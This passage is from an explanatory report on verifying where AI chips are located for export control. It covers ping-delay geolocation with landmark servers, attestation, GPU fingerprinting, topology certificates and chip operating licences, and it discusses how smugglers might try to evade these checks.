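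Some links are faster than ordinary fibre, such as those that use radio or lasers for part of the way. To allow for them, the landmark can use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no link can exceed. The bound then becomes 150t, and the same reply puts the chip within 1,500 km, which still rules out Shenzhen and Hainan.

Under the vacuum limit, a landmark needs faster replies to rule out the same places, and some chips that are where their owners say they are can't reply that fast. After some experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought that chips fairly close to a landmark might fail this test more than half the time. That may not matter much in Southeast Asia, because a reply from Kuala Lumpur to Singapore needs only about 3 milliseconds in fibre if the route is direct, and anything under 17 milliseconds excludes Shenzhen even at the vacuum speed.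 The margin is smaller where the permitted and forbidden countries are closer together.

### Why a slow reply does not help a smuggler

The owner of a chip can easily delay its reply to a ping, but cannot make it reply before the ping arrives, because each ping contains a new random number that the reply has to include. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) uses this precaution in a system for checking the locations of servers in a decentralised network.

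If the chip registered in Kuala Lumpur is really in Shenzhen, a signal from Singapore will take at least 26 milliseconds to reach it and return through fibre, so the possible area will always include Shenzhen. If the owner adds 14 milliseconds of delay, the radius grows from 2,600 to 4,000 km and the area includes more of China. Once the round-trip time exceeds 200 milliseconds, the radius is more than 20,000 km, half the Earth's circumference, and the measurement cannot rule out any location.

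Brass and Aarne recommend a hard limit on how long the reply can take. If it takes longer than a set number of milliseconds, the regulator cannot rule out that the chip is in a restricted country, and treats it as though it might be. This gives honest owners a reason to keep their connections fast. AI Frontiers notes that a very large possible area for the chip's location may itself be a sign of tampering.

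Using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server elsewhere, has the same effect. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with eight machines in Europe and South America that falsely claimed to be in the United States. The paper used reply times to calculate each machine's "uncertainty", the furthest it could be from its claimed location. The uncertainty was at least about 5,000 km without a VPN, and rose to more than 9,000 km in the worst cases with a VPN server in the United States, because the VPN made the route longer. The test was small, but the result is what physics predicts.

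### Clearing a chip and finding one

Brass and Aarne distinguish two tasks. The "Anti-Smuggling Geolocation Problem" is to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country, and one fast reply to one landmark can be enough. The "General Geolocation Problem" is to locate a chip with no prior idea of where it is. This needs several landmarks in different directions. Each landmark gives a circle that must contain the chip, so the chip is somewhere in the area where the circles overlap.

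That area can be very large, because data doesn't travel in straight lines. A message from Moscow to a website hosted in New York might go through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, which adds about 3,500 km to the direct distance of 7,500 km. A nearer city can even have a longer delay than a more distant one. Brass and Aarne found that the average round trip from Seoul took about 356 milliseconds to Shanghai and about 349 to Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times further away. Both figures are consistent with the rule that distance can't exceed 100t, but they would be badly misleading as estimates of distance.

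Algorithms that estimate the most likely position are also easier to fool than those that only set an upper limit on distance. An owner can shift the estimated position by slowing the replies to some landmarks more than others. Brass and Aarne cite experiments by Gill and colleagues (2010), who shifted the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. This would matter if a regulator used the estimate to find a chip, but less if the chip only had to show that it was close to a landmark in a permitted country, since slowing the replies cannot provide that proof.

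The simpler task also needs fewer landmarks. Brass and Aarne expect that a few landmarks each would cover North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are mostly far from China and Russia. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, each major city or subregion might need its own landmark. They think several dozen would be enough worldwide. AI Frontiers gives a figure of fewer than 500 for good accuracy worldwide, and says a system aimed at countries where smuggling is a concern could probably be smaller.

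Their case study shows how clearing a chip would work. A Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A message between data centres in Tokyo and Osaka takes 4.665 milliseconds one way on average, according to ping data from WonderNetwork, an internet hosting company. A chip with that delay must be within 933 km of Osaka. A circle of that radius stops just short of China, so Brass and Aarne consider it implausible that the chip is in China. The circle includes part of North Korea, but they think it extremely unlikely that a chip in such an isolated network could reach Osaka in less than 5 milliseconds.

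In the other half of the case study, the company resells the chip to a restricted Chinese buyer, who installs it in Shanghai. The one-way signal time to Osaka is now 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip must be within 4,848 km of Osaka. A circle of that radius covers Japan but also most of China. The measurement doesn't prove that the chip has moved to China, but it no longer rules it out, and a regulator would have good reason to investigate.

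The result for Tokyo depends on using the speed of light in fibre. At the vacuum speed, a delay of 4.665 milliseconds would allow a distance of about 1,400 km from Osaka, and Shanghai is only about 1,360 km away. A cautious regulator therefore could not use this measurement to rule out Shanghai for a chip that was really in Tokyo. Adding a landmark in Tokyo would be a simple fix. The case study assumes there is none, but a real system would surely have one.

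### The seven steps of the implementation proposal

A later IAPS document, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, turns the idea into a seven-step procedure. It draws on interviews with seven professors, including Katharina Kohls, one of VerLoc's two developers.

The operator first sets up landmarks, which can be ordinary servers rented from cloud companies. They should be most numerous where legal buyers receive many chips and near the borders of restricted countries, with particular attention to Taiwan and South Korea. Some cloud companies carry traffic over private networks that add delay, so IAPS prefers data centres with direct connections to the internet providers that chip owners use. In countries with less developed networks, a provider may send even domestic messages abroad and back, which makes a nearby chip look distant.

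An attacker who controls a landmark can make it report false times. Brass and Aarne cite work by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. Landmark servers inside China would locate chips there more precisely, but Chinese agents could physically reach those servers. There is little need to take that risk if the aim is only to show that chips are still in permitted countries.

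The landmarks then calibrate the system by pinging each other and recording how delay relates to distance on real routes. The physical limit often far overstates the distance. In measurements by Sheng and colleagues, a round trip of 30 milliseconds corresponded to distances of about 400 to 1,500 km, while the fibre formula would allow 3,000 km. IAPS proposes drawing a curve so that about 95 percent of the measured distances fall below it, and using that curve as the maximum distance for each delay. The operator has to update the curve as networks change.

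Calibration makes the distance estimate more precise but less certain. In about 5 percent of the measurements, the true distance was greater than the curve allows. An owner with an unusually fast private link could also make a chip look closer than it is. Brass and Aarne consider such links a real weakness that a determined opponent could exploit, and only the limit set by the speed of light in a vacuum holds for every link. A sensible operator might use the calibrated curve for routine checks and the physical limits when the result has serious consequences, though the proposal doesn't specify this.

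In the third step, the chip's owner must set up the data centre's network to let the messages through, because firewalls normally block pings from unknown sources. IAPS wants governments to tell owners clearly that regular contact with the landmarks is a condition of having the chips. Governments would enforce this with penalties and perhaps, once the system has proved accurate, with chips that slow down or stop after failed checks.

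The chip then connects to a landmark and proves its identity by attestation, so that another machine can't answer in its place. That landmark passes the chip's address to the other landmarks within range of the chip's claimed location.

In the fifth step, each of these landmarks pings the chip, typically 20 times, and keeps only the shortest round-trip time. Congestion can only lengthen a round trip, so the shortest time includes the least extra delay and is a better measure than the average. Kohls and Diaz use the same principle with 200 pings per measurement.

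The landmarks convert their shortest times into distances, sign the results cryptographically and combine them into a probable region. IAPS favours the method of Sheng and colleagues, which starts from the claimed location and calculates how far from there the chip could be in each direction. It assumes that a certain share of landmarks may report false measurements, and discards that share of the most favourable measurements in every direction so that a few false reports can't make a distant chip look close. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative that uses past data to estimate how likely each location is given each landmark's delay, then picks the location that best fits all the delays.

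The last step is to repeat everything over several hours or days and flag a chip only if the suspicious readings persist. Before starting a formal investigation, the operator can trace the messages' route, compare the result with databases of internet addresses and ask the internet provider how it routes its traffic. Regular checks also establish a normal delay for each chip. As Brass and Aarne suggest, a sudden change in that delay could mean that someone has moved the chip or that the data centre has changed its internet provider.

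### How accurate the measurements are

IAPS says the system needs to be accurate to between tens and low hundreds of kilometres, and relies on two experiments to show this is possible. It somewhat overstates both results, summarising them as accuracy within 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks and similar precision in the United States with 450.

The European figure comes from Kohls and Diaz, who tested VerLoc on Nym, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. Of the 3,460 usable servers, they examined 943 in Europe. They located each one by timing its exchanges with 80 reference servers, chosen at random from the same network. The median error was 60 km, but the average was 178 km because a minority of the estimates were far off. With 40 reference servers instead of 80, the median changed by less than half a kilometre.

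Some of this error may come from the recorded server locations rather than the method. The servers' operators had typed in the name of their nearest town, and Kohls and Diaz used the centre of that town as the true location, so a wrong entry would count as measurement error. Kohls and Diaz also gave every server a confidence score, based on how well its delays matched the claimed locations. The median error was 55 km for the two-thirds of servers with good scores and 256 km for the rest, so the scores often indicated which estimates were poor.

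In simulations of 1,000 servers across 15 European countries, VerLoc had a median error of 103 km and placed servers in the right country 92 percent of the time. Spain is in a corner of the continent, so most of the reference servers were on one side of it. This lopsided arrangement was associated with 95 percent of the failures in Spain, but only about 20 percent of those in Romania, which is more central. A landmark network for chips should therefore surround the places it covers, which may be difficult for countries on a coast or next to China.

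Sheng and colleagues instead measured uncertainty, meaning the furthest a machine could be from its claimed location. A machine that is exactly at its claimed location can therefore still have an uncertainty of several hundred kilometres. They timed replies from 450 US machines in RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices, and varied the number of landmarks.

| Landmarks | Honest machines with uncertainty under 100 km | Honest machines with uncertainty under 1,000 km |
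|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% | about 80% |
| 37 | about 25% | about 85% |
| 450 | about 45% | about 95% |

For more than half of the true location claims, the test could not confirm that the machine was within 100 km of the claimed location, even with 450 landmarks. A 1,000 km limit is more useful. Sheng and colleagues also tested false claims that 206 machines in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico were on the US mainland. All 206 had an uncertainty of more than 1,000 km, so rejecting every machine above that limit would have caught every false claim. It would also have rejected 5 percent of the true claims with 450 landmarks and 20 percent with 22. Raising the limit to 1,500 km cut the false rejections with 450 landmarks to 2 percent, but accepted a tenth of the false claims.

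Much of this performance depended on calibration. When Sheng and colleagues replaced their calibrated curves with the speed of light in fibre, the share of honest machines with an uncertainty under 1,000 km fell from 95 to 67 percent. Bounds that are harder to cheat, such as this one, clear fewer honest machines.

A false-rejection rate of 5 percent would be a serious problem for chips. If a regulator checked 100,000 chips that were all where their owners claimed, it would wrongly reject 5,000, and each rejection would need an explanation. Repeating the checks would help with temporary congestion but not with the persistent failures, which Sheng and colleagues attribute to poor connections with neighbouring internet providers. However, thousands of chips in one data centre share the same connection, so a single extra landmark nearby could prevent false rejections for all of them. Large data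 centres also probably have better connections than many of the machines in these tests.

Neither experiment involved AI chips, and both took place in regions with dense, well-connected networks. IAPS acknowledges that accuracy still needs to be tested in the permitted countries. Results from Malaysia, Thailand or the United Arab Emirates would be more relevant to smuggling than results from Germany or Texas. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips, which suggests that the chips are not the main obstacle.

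### Sites near borders

Scher and Thiergart also describe ping-based tracking as having relatively low precision. This matters more the closer a chip is to restricted territory. A landmark can rule out a place R km away only if the chip replies in less than R/100 milliseconds, or R/150 milliseconds if signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Brass and Aarne give Seoul and Gdansk as examples of cities close to restricted territory. The reply-time limits below are shorter for these cities than for Singapore, and so harder to meet.

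| Landmark | Place to rule out | Approximate distance | Reply must take less than (fibre) | Reply must take less than (vacuum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

A chip that really was in Gdansk would need an excellent connection to a landmark in the same city to pass, and signing its reply could use up much of the time allowed. If the regulator accepted slower replies to avoid rejecting honest owners, a company could register a chip in Gdansk and run it in Kaliningrad, because the measurements would fit both cities.

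More landmarks around the data centre would help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes adding tamper-resistant security hardware to AI chips, notes that location checks can be very precise if the landmark is very close. For sites near a border, IAPS would also consider newer satellite signals that receivers can authenticate, such as those from Europe's Galileo system. The owner would have to install an antenna, but might accept that if the data centre's position were otherwise in doubt.

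A registry also helps, because it gives the landmarks a specific location to test. Brass and Aarne argue that a smuggler would then need chips registered fairly close to where they will be used. A buyer in Kaliningrad could use chips registered in Gdansk, but a buyer in South Africa would find it very hard to pass off chips registered in Canada. The slower replies needed to make both countries plausible would attract attention.

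### What the landmark learns

Low precision benefits owners who worry about privacy. Tao Burga told AI Frontiers that a check would reveal nothing about what a customer is doing with the chip and would not show its exact location. Landmarks could still gradually build a record of which chips are in which region, which a rival state or company might want.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests reversing the roles, so that the chip pings the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, measures the delay and works out its own location. The chip would then issue a signed statement that it is in a permitted area, without revealing anything more. This could suit states that want to verify an agreement without disclosing where their data centres are. But the regulator would have to trust the chip's clock and software, so the proposal relies on tamper-resistant hardware.

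The chip would also need to verify that the landmark is real. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that the owner of a private data centre could imitate Google's servers, so that a chip would falsely register as being 5 milliseconds from one of them. He proposes that the landmark authenticate its messages as well.

### Chips that do not answer

Signal delay can only locate a chip that is switched on and able to reach a landmark. Avellar and Grunewald point out that this excludes the period between export and installation, when chips are in boxes, lorries and warehouses. In the Supermicro case, the servers allegedly went to China soon after delivery to a firm in Southeast Asia. A landmark would not have detected the move, and could only have shown later that the firm's servers had never made contact or were replying from too far away.

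A smuggler can also keep a chip off the internet permanently. The chips in a data centre can work together over its internal network, so an isolated site can still train a model, although selling its computing power to outside customers would be less convenient. Delay measurements alone therefore do not prevent anyone from using a smuggled chip. They let honest owners show that their chips are where they should be, which leaves a list of chips whose locations nobody has confirmed.

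Some chips will be silent for innocent reasons. An owner may keep spares in storage, send a server for repair or lose internet access. A bank or government laboratory may deliberately isolate its machines for security. IAPS would require owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning, which would explain some of these cases. The regulator would also have to decide how long a new chip may take to make first contact, how long it may then stay silent, and what an owner with an isolated network should provide instead.

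Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay checks first, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. This could make inspections much more productive than choosing chips at random from a registry. If 95 percent of a company's 10,000 chips respond promptly from the right area, inspectors can concentrate on the other 500. They would still need to visit some of the sites that pass, in case someone has faked the replies. But a company that had sold 500 chips could no longer hide the loss among the 9,500 it kept.

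## Proving which chip answered

A fast reply shows that some computer is close to the landmark, but not which one. An owner could sell a registered chip to a buyer in China and leave an ordinary server behind to answer the pings. Delay checks therefore only work if each reply also proves which chip sent it. Most proposals use attestation, a signed proof of identity that recent AI chips can already produce. Two research papers from 2026 instead describe attempts to recognise a chip by small physical differences.

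### How attestation works

Attestation uses two linked numbers called keys. The chip signs messages with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. According to Edgeless Systems, a security software company, every Nvidia H100 has its own private key, stored permanently in fuses during production. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.

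A location check then takes four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before, and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends back the result. It can also sign a digest of its firmware, a short code that changes if anyone alters the firmware.
3. The landmark stops its clock when the reply arrives, and works out how far away the chip could be.
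4. The landmark checks the signature with the chip's public key, checks that Nvidia issued the certificate, and looks the chip up in the registry.

If the challenge never changed, the owner could record one signed reply and have another computer repeat it for years.

The fourth step can be slow, but it can happen after the clock has stopped. Intel's online service for checking attestations forwards evidence from Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia's verification service. Intel warns that a long delay there can cause the challenge to expire before the check finishes.

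Attestation could also help inspectors who visit a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a first screen and then asking a powered-on chip to attest. The second step could have exposed the dummy servers in the Supermicro case, which had convincing stickers but no way to sign an attestation.

### The computer between the chip and the landmark

Most GPUs can't carry out this exchange alone. According to IAPS, the server's central processor (CPU) has to handle the communication. The owner controls that CPU, so it must only pass on messages that the GPU has signed, and it must not be able to copy the GPU's key or use it remotely.

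An owner could move a GPU from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen but leave the CPU behind. If the key stays inside the GPU, the CPU has to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. That adds at least 25 milliseconds in fibre, so the reply reaches the landmark in Singapore suspiciously late. But if the CPU has a copy of the key, it can sign the challenge itself, and the GPU will seem to be in Kuala Lumpur. IAPS notes that some newer products put the CPU and GPU together, which limits how far apart they can be.

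Signing also adds to the measured delay, which makes checks near a border harder to pass. A forum post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, proposes measuring the network delay separately with an ordinary ping. The post assumes that signing takes less than a millisecond or a constant time. If a regulator subtracted too much for signing, a distant chip would look closer than it is, so it is safer to leave the signing time in.

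### How well the chip protects its key

Chipmakers developed this kind of attestation for confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data secret from the company that runs the machine. It protects well against someone who controls the software, but much less well against someone who can open the server. Flashbots, a blockchain research group, explains that designers generally treat physical attacks as out of scope. Customers therefore have to trust the hosting company to keep attackers away from the hardware, but in a smuggling case the hosting company may be the attacker.

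Nvidia's confidential computing is not intended to resist advanced physical attacks, according to a company document that Tee and Happel (2026) cite in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They think someone with specialised laboratory equipment might be able to extract the keys. But James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* still lists protecting the key from the chip's owner as an open research question.

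Even a successful attack might not be worthwhile. Each H100 has its own key, so a smuggler with 1,000 chips would have to extract 1,000 keys without breaking the chips. That could be too expensive for an ordinary reseller, though perhaps not for a state. A software flaw that exposed many keys at once would be far more serious.

Someone could also steal the key that Nvidia uses to sign certificates. The thief could then create a new key and a convincing certificate for any chip. A registry could limit the damage by recording each chip's public key at the factory, because the forged certificate would contain a different key.

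Better physical protection would make all these checks more reliable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that location verification needs only a dependable proof of identity, so a chip could have a well-protected key without the rest of the security hardware the paper proposes.

### The H100 prototype

The H100 prototype that Avellar and Grunewald mention combined attestation with delay measurement, but its supporters have published very little about it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's servers. This supports the IAPS proposal to rent landmarks. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for a legal requirement to verify chip locations, cites working H100 prototypes as evidence that the method is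 feasible.

None of these accounts names the builder or reports the number of chips or sites, a reply time, or an error rate. They support the claim that an H100 can identify itself to a landmark in a timed exchange. They don't show how accurately the prototype located the chip, or whether it would work if the owner tried to cheat.

It is also unclear how easily Nvidia could extend the method to chips it has already sold. Petrie says the key is already in place and that a firmware update would be enough. Avellar and Grunewald's rollout steps include giving each chip a unique secret key and storing it in a secure component. If chips already sold needed new keys, Nvidia would have to deliver the keys without letting the chips' owners copy them. Nvidia's own location software uses the GPUs' confidential-computing features, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification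 tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). It will start with the Blackwell generation, which TechInformed says has stronger attestation than earlier chips.

Independent attempts to break such systems would be more informative than another demonstration. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan for such tests. Lucid, which develops verification technology, would build the system, and a government-funded institute would attack it, including by trying to fake attestation. Lucid would not see the test plan in advance, and the results would be public even if they were bad. One target is to detect when someone moves GPUs without permission.

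### Recognising a chip by its manufacturing differences

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips without a key. Like a physically unclonable function, their method relies on tiny manufacturing differences, but it needs no extra circuit in the chip. Before sale, someone would run test programs on each GPU and record the results as its fingerprint. Later, the chip would repeat a test for a trusted server, which would compare the result with the record and time the reply.

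Their test makes different parts of the GPU race each other. A GPU contains many streaming multiprocessors, which are groups of processing units that work in parallel. In each round, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) on each multiprocessor races to read a shared counter and increase it by one. The number it reads shows its place in the order. This order varies from GPU to GPU, so the results of many rounds together form a fingerprint.

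A single fingerprint would be easy to copy and send again, so the server also supplies a seed, a number that determines which threads take part and how long each one waits. Every seed produces a different fingerprint, and the server uses each seed only once.

Tee and Happel tested the method on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran each of two seeds ten times on each GPU, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the record and the other two as later checks. For each check, they then found the closest recorded fingerprint by adding up the differences between the two lists of numbers.

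| Method | Correct GPU identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run per check | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

An error rate of 1.2 percent is promising for 24 chips of the same model, but a real system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands or even millions. Tee and Happel expect this to require more fingerprints at both stages. Their test also always chose the closest GPU in the record, whereas a regulator would need a cut-off for rejecting a chip that didn't match well enough. The accuracy figures don't show how often a cut-off would reject the correct chip or accept a substitute.

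The length of the test is a bigger problem for locating chips. The round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen takes 26 milliseconds, less than 1 percent of the test's 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made the test run 1 percent faster could hide a move from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner might speed up the program or the chip, and that natural variation in the running time could also hide a move. But they don't report how much the running time varied, and they didn't combine the fingerprints with any measurements of distance. They have shown that a GPU can be recognised without a key, but not yet that the method can locate one.

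The server also needs a new seed for every check, so the record must contain enough seeds for the chip's whole working life. One check a week for five years would use 260 seeds. With eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, recording them would take about 100 minutes per GPU. That seems possible for an expensive chip, but it would noticeably lengthen factory testing.

Tee and Happel also leave for future work whether fingerprints might change as a chip ages, heats up, travels or restarts, and whether someone might learn to simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint without having it. They suggest developing many different tests and keeping some unused, so that an attacker who had defeated all the known ones could still fail the next check. The unused tests would need to be ready before the chips were sold, because the server needs a recorded result to compare with the new one.

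### Topology certificates

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) consider a customer who rents a GPU and wants to know whether the cloud company supplied the right one. Many rented GPUs don't give the customer access to attestation, but the customer can still run a program that measures how long each multiprocessor takes to read from different parts of the GPU's memory. The results form a map of delays that reflects the chip's internal layout, or topology.

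The program summarises the map in a small file called a topology certificate. The file also contains evidence of the machine's location, along with hashes, which are short codes that reveal whether anyone has changed the records. Someone else can check the file without a GPU or a key from the chipmaker.

Alpay and Alpay tested five rented Nvidia GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. The map of the RTX 5090 barely changed during six hours at full load, typically varying by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025 percent of the average delay. The maps also revealed the type of chip. The V100's memory behaved as a single unit, while the H200 and B200 each had two halves, with a delay of about 30 cycles for reading across the divide. A cloud company that supplied a V100 in place of an H200 would therefore be easy to catch.

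The evidence that the maps identify individual chips is weaker. A classifier told the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 apart with 100 percent accuracy, but these are different products with different numbers of multiprocessors. For chips of the same model, Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research. Tee and Happel's experiment with 24 H200s is a more relevant test for a regulator worried that someone has swapped one H200 for another.

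The team used the RIPE Atlas network to time replies from the rented machines. With 168 usable measurements, they placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. With fewer landmarks near the V100, they could only place it within 270 km. In both cases the measurements ruled out all 11 false locations. An earlier attempt, in which a rented machine in Sofia timed its own connections to 30 reference points, was much less precise and could not rule out Reykjavik.

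Alpay and Alpay argue that the map prevents an owner from using a substitute machine to answer the location check, since the substitute would have a different map. However, the B200 test timed the machine's network replies and measured its memory delays separately. The hashes show that nobody has altered either record, but they don't prove that the machine answering the network check contained the mapped GPU. Their proposal also has no equivalent of Tee and Happel's changing seeds, so it isn't clear what would stop a dishonest owner from reusing an old map.

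The paper acknowledges that its method is not tamper-proof and recommends the chipmaker's attestation where available. The method's main advantage is that it works on chips without attestation.

### Trust, older chips and stolen keys

| | Attestation | Fingerprints recorded before sale | Topology certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the regulator must trust | The chipmaker, which issues the certificates | Whoever records and stores the fingerprints | Whoever makes the first map |
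| Chips already sold | The H100 and later data-centre GPUs, probably after an update | Only after a supervised first measurement | Many models, including older and consumer GPUs, after a first measurement |
| What a thief could use | A chip's private key, to answer in its place | The stored fingerprints, as ready-made answers | A copied map, if the system accepts old results |

For US export enforcement, trusting Nvidia's certificates is a fairly small step, since the government already relies on the company for sales records. Trust would be harder to establish in an agreement between the United States and China. Chinese inspectors would have to believe that an American company had not given its chips false identities, and American inspectors would have to trust Chinese chipmakers in the same way. Fingerprints could help if both sides watched the first measurements and kept their own records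 of them. Each side would then have to protect its records, because a leak would give cheats the expected answers.

A chipmaker that learns of a stolen key can cancel the key's certificate, but the chip's honest owner then needs another way to prove its identity. An inspector could identify the chip by running the fingerprint test on it in person. The test's 2.9-second running time would not matter, because the inspector would already know where the chip was.

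## Chips that need a licence to run

Registries, delay checks and attestation can all reveal that a chip has gone to Shenzhen, but the chip keeps working there and US officials can't take it back. Several researchers have therefore proposed chips that stop or slow down unless their owners keep renewing an operating licence, a signed permission that expires. Licensing could also disable chips that delay checks can't reach because smugglers keep them offline.

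An operating licence is a small file that the chip itself checks. It is different from an export licence, which is a legal approval that BIS grants to a seller.

### A security module on every chip

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposes putting a hardened security module on all high-performance data-centre AI chips. The module would check that the chip's firmware is genuine and up to date and, where the rules require it, that the chip has its own current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from running. The chipmaker or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and could refuse to do so if the owner had acquired the chip in breach of export controls or wouldn't take part in a legally required check.

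Similar technology is already in use. iPhones block unauthorised apps, and Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. CNAS acknowledges that such commercial products are not typically designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

CNAS suggests starting with chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion, and linking their operating licences to the terms of their export licences. Those terms limit where the chips may go, so a regulator could require a chip to pass a location check before each renewal of its operating licence.

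Without a condition like this, the scheme would be easy to cheat. A Malaysian reseller that secretly sent 1,000 chips to Shenzhen could keep applying for licences in its own name and email the licence files to the buyer. A delay check with attestation would expose this.

### Offline licensing

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, also proposed operating licences in January 2024, under the name "offline licensing". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes the three parts of their design: a licence that sets how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when it has used up its allowance. The meter is in the chip, so it needs no network connection.

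The meter could count hours, energy, arithmetic operations or data sent to memory. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. All AI chips can count these cycles, and the count closely tracks how long a chip has been in use. A chip probably also has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering.

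Petrie's design is a minimal version of offline licensing that a chipmaker might be able to deliver as a firmware update. Petrie describes it in enough detail to trace what would happen to a single chip over a licence period.

### One chip through a licence period

Suppose a data centre in Kuala Lumpur has an H100 with Petrie's firmware. The regulator issues a licence containing the chip's identifier, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, and signs it with a private key. In Petrie's example, the allowance is 10^15 cycles, which lasts just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100.

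When the chip starts, it first verifies its firmware and then looks for a licence in its memory. It accepts the licence only if:

- the identifier matches its own;
- the licence number is higher than any it has used before;
- the allowance is reasonable, for example not negative;
- the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

The chip then records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to its meter. The chip works normally while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. It can resume if the owner has already loaded one.

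To renew a licence, the owner sends the regulator a list of chip identifiers. Petrie would also let the regulator ask who owns the chips, what they are used for and where they are. Chipmakers could distribute the signed licences through their existing servers, but Petrie doesn't think chipmakers should decide who gets one, since they might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. Before issuing more licences, the regulator could require attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. Otherwise the owner could stockpile licences and keep running the chip long after the regulator refused to renew.

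If the regulator refuses to renew a chip's licence, the chip keeps running until it has used up its allowance and any spare licence, because the design has no remote off switch. If the owner moved the chip to Shenzhen just after a renewal and sent one spare licence with it, the buyer would get about two weeks of use. After that, the chip would stop computing and only produce a licence request.

Losing the internet connection doesn't stop the chip either. The owner of an isolated network can email the list of identifiers from another computer and carry the licences in by hand. But if renewal depends on a delay check, the owner would need another proof of location, such as an inspection.

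In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current licence, so it needs a spare licence to restart. The chip also has to record each licence in memory that the owner can't alter. Petrie suggests using eFuses, tiny fuses that the chip can blow only once, but an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse and 100 were free, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover five years, and longer if the chip often lost power.

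If a chip has no suitable memory, it could instead create a new request containing random data each time it starts, and wait for the regulator to sign it. This would prevent anyone from reusing an old approval, but the chip would need a reply every time it restarted.

### Limiting which chips can work together

RAND's other design, the "fixed set", limits how many chips can work together. The manufacturer assembles chips into a pod, where they can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. A smuggled pod would still work in Shenzhen, but its buyer would struggle to combine many pods into a supercomputer.

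The limit works because chips that train a model together must constantly combine their results. If a model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each adjustment takes two bytes, one complete set of adjustments is 200 gigabytes. Sending it takes 0.4 seconds at 500 gigabytes per second, but more than three minutes at 1 gigabyte per second.

The pod needs a hardware root of trust, a protected component that can verify the other parts and detect new connections or altered firmware. Encrypting the links between chips could also help enforce the limit. The H100 can already encrypt its connection to the server's CPU, but encrypting its faster links to other GPUs would probably require extra circuits. The operator also needs a secure way to replace chips that break down. In a more flexible variant called the "adjustable cap", each chip checks the identity of the chips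 it connects to, and a regulator can raise or lower the number allowed.

Someone who breaks into a few chips could use them to connect pods, whereas defeating an operating licence could require breaking into every chip. Better distributed training methods, which need less communication between sites, would also weaken the fixed set much more than they would weaken licensing.

### Guarantee processors and rival states

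Under a treaty, a rival government might have to accept hardware in its own data centres that could restrict its chips. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to make this acceptable. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding them to AI chips for use in international governance. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that there be no practical way to bypass the check without permanently destroying the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

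The design adds a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this processor monitors all instructions and data passing between the AI chip and the outside world. It could therefore enforce an operating licence or a limit on training. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip.

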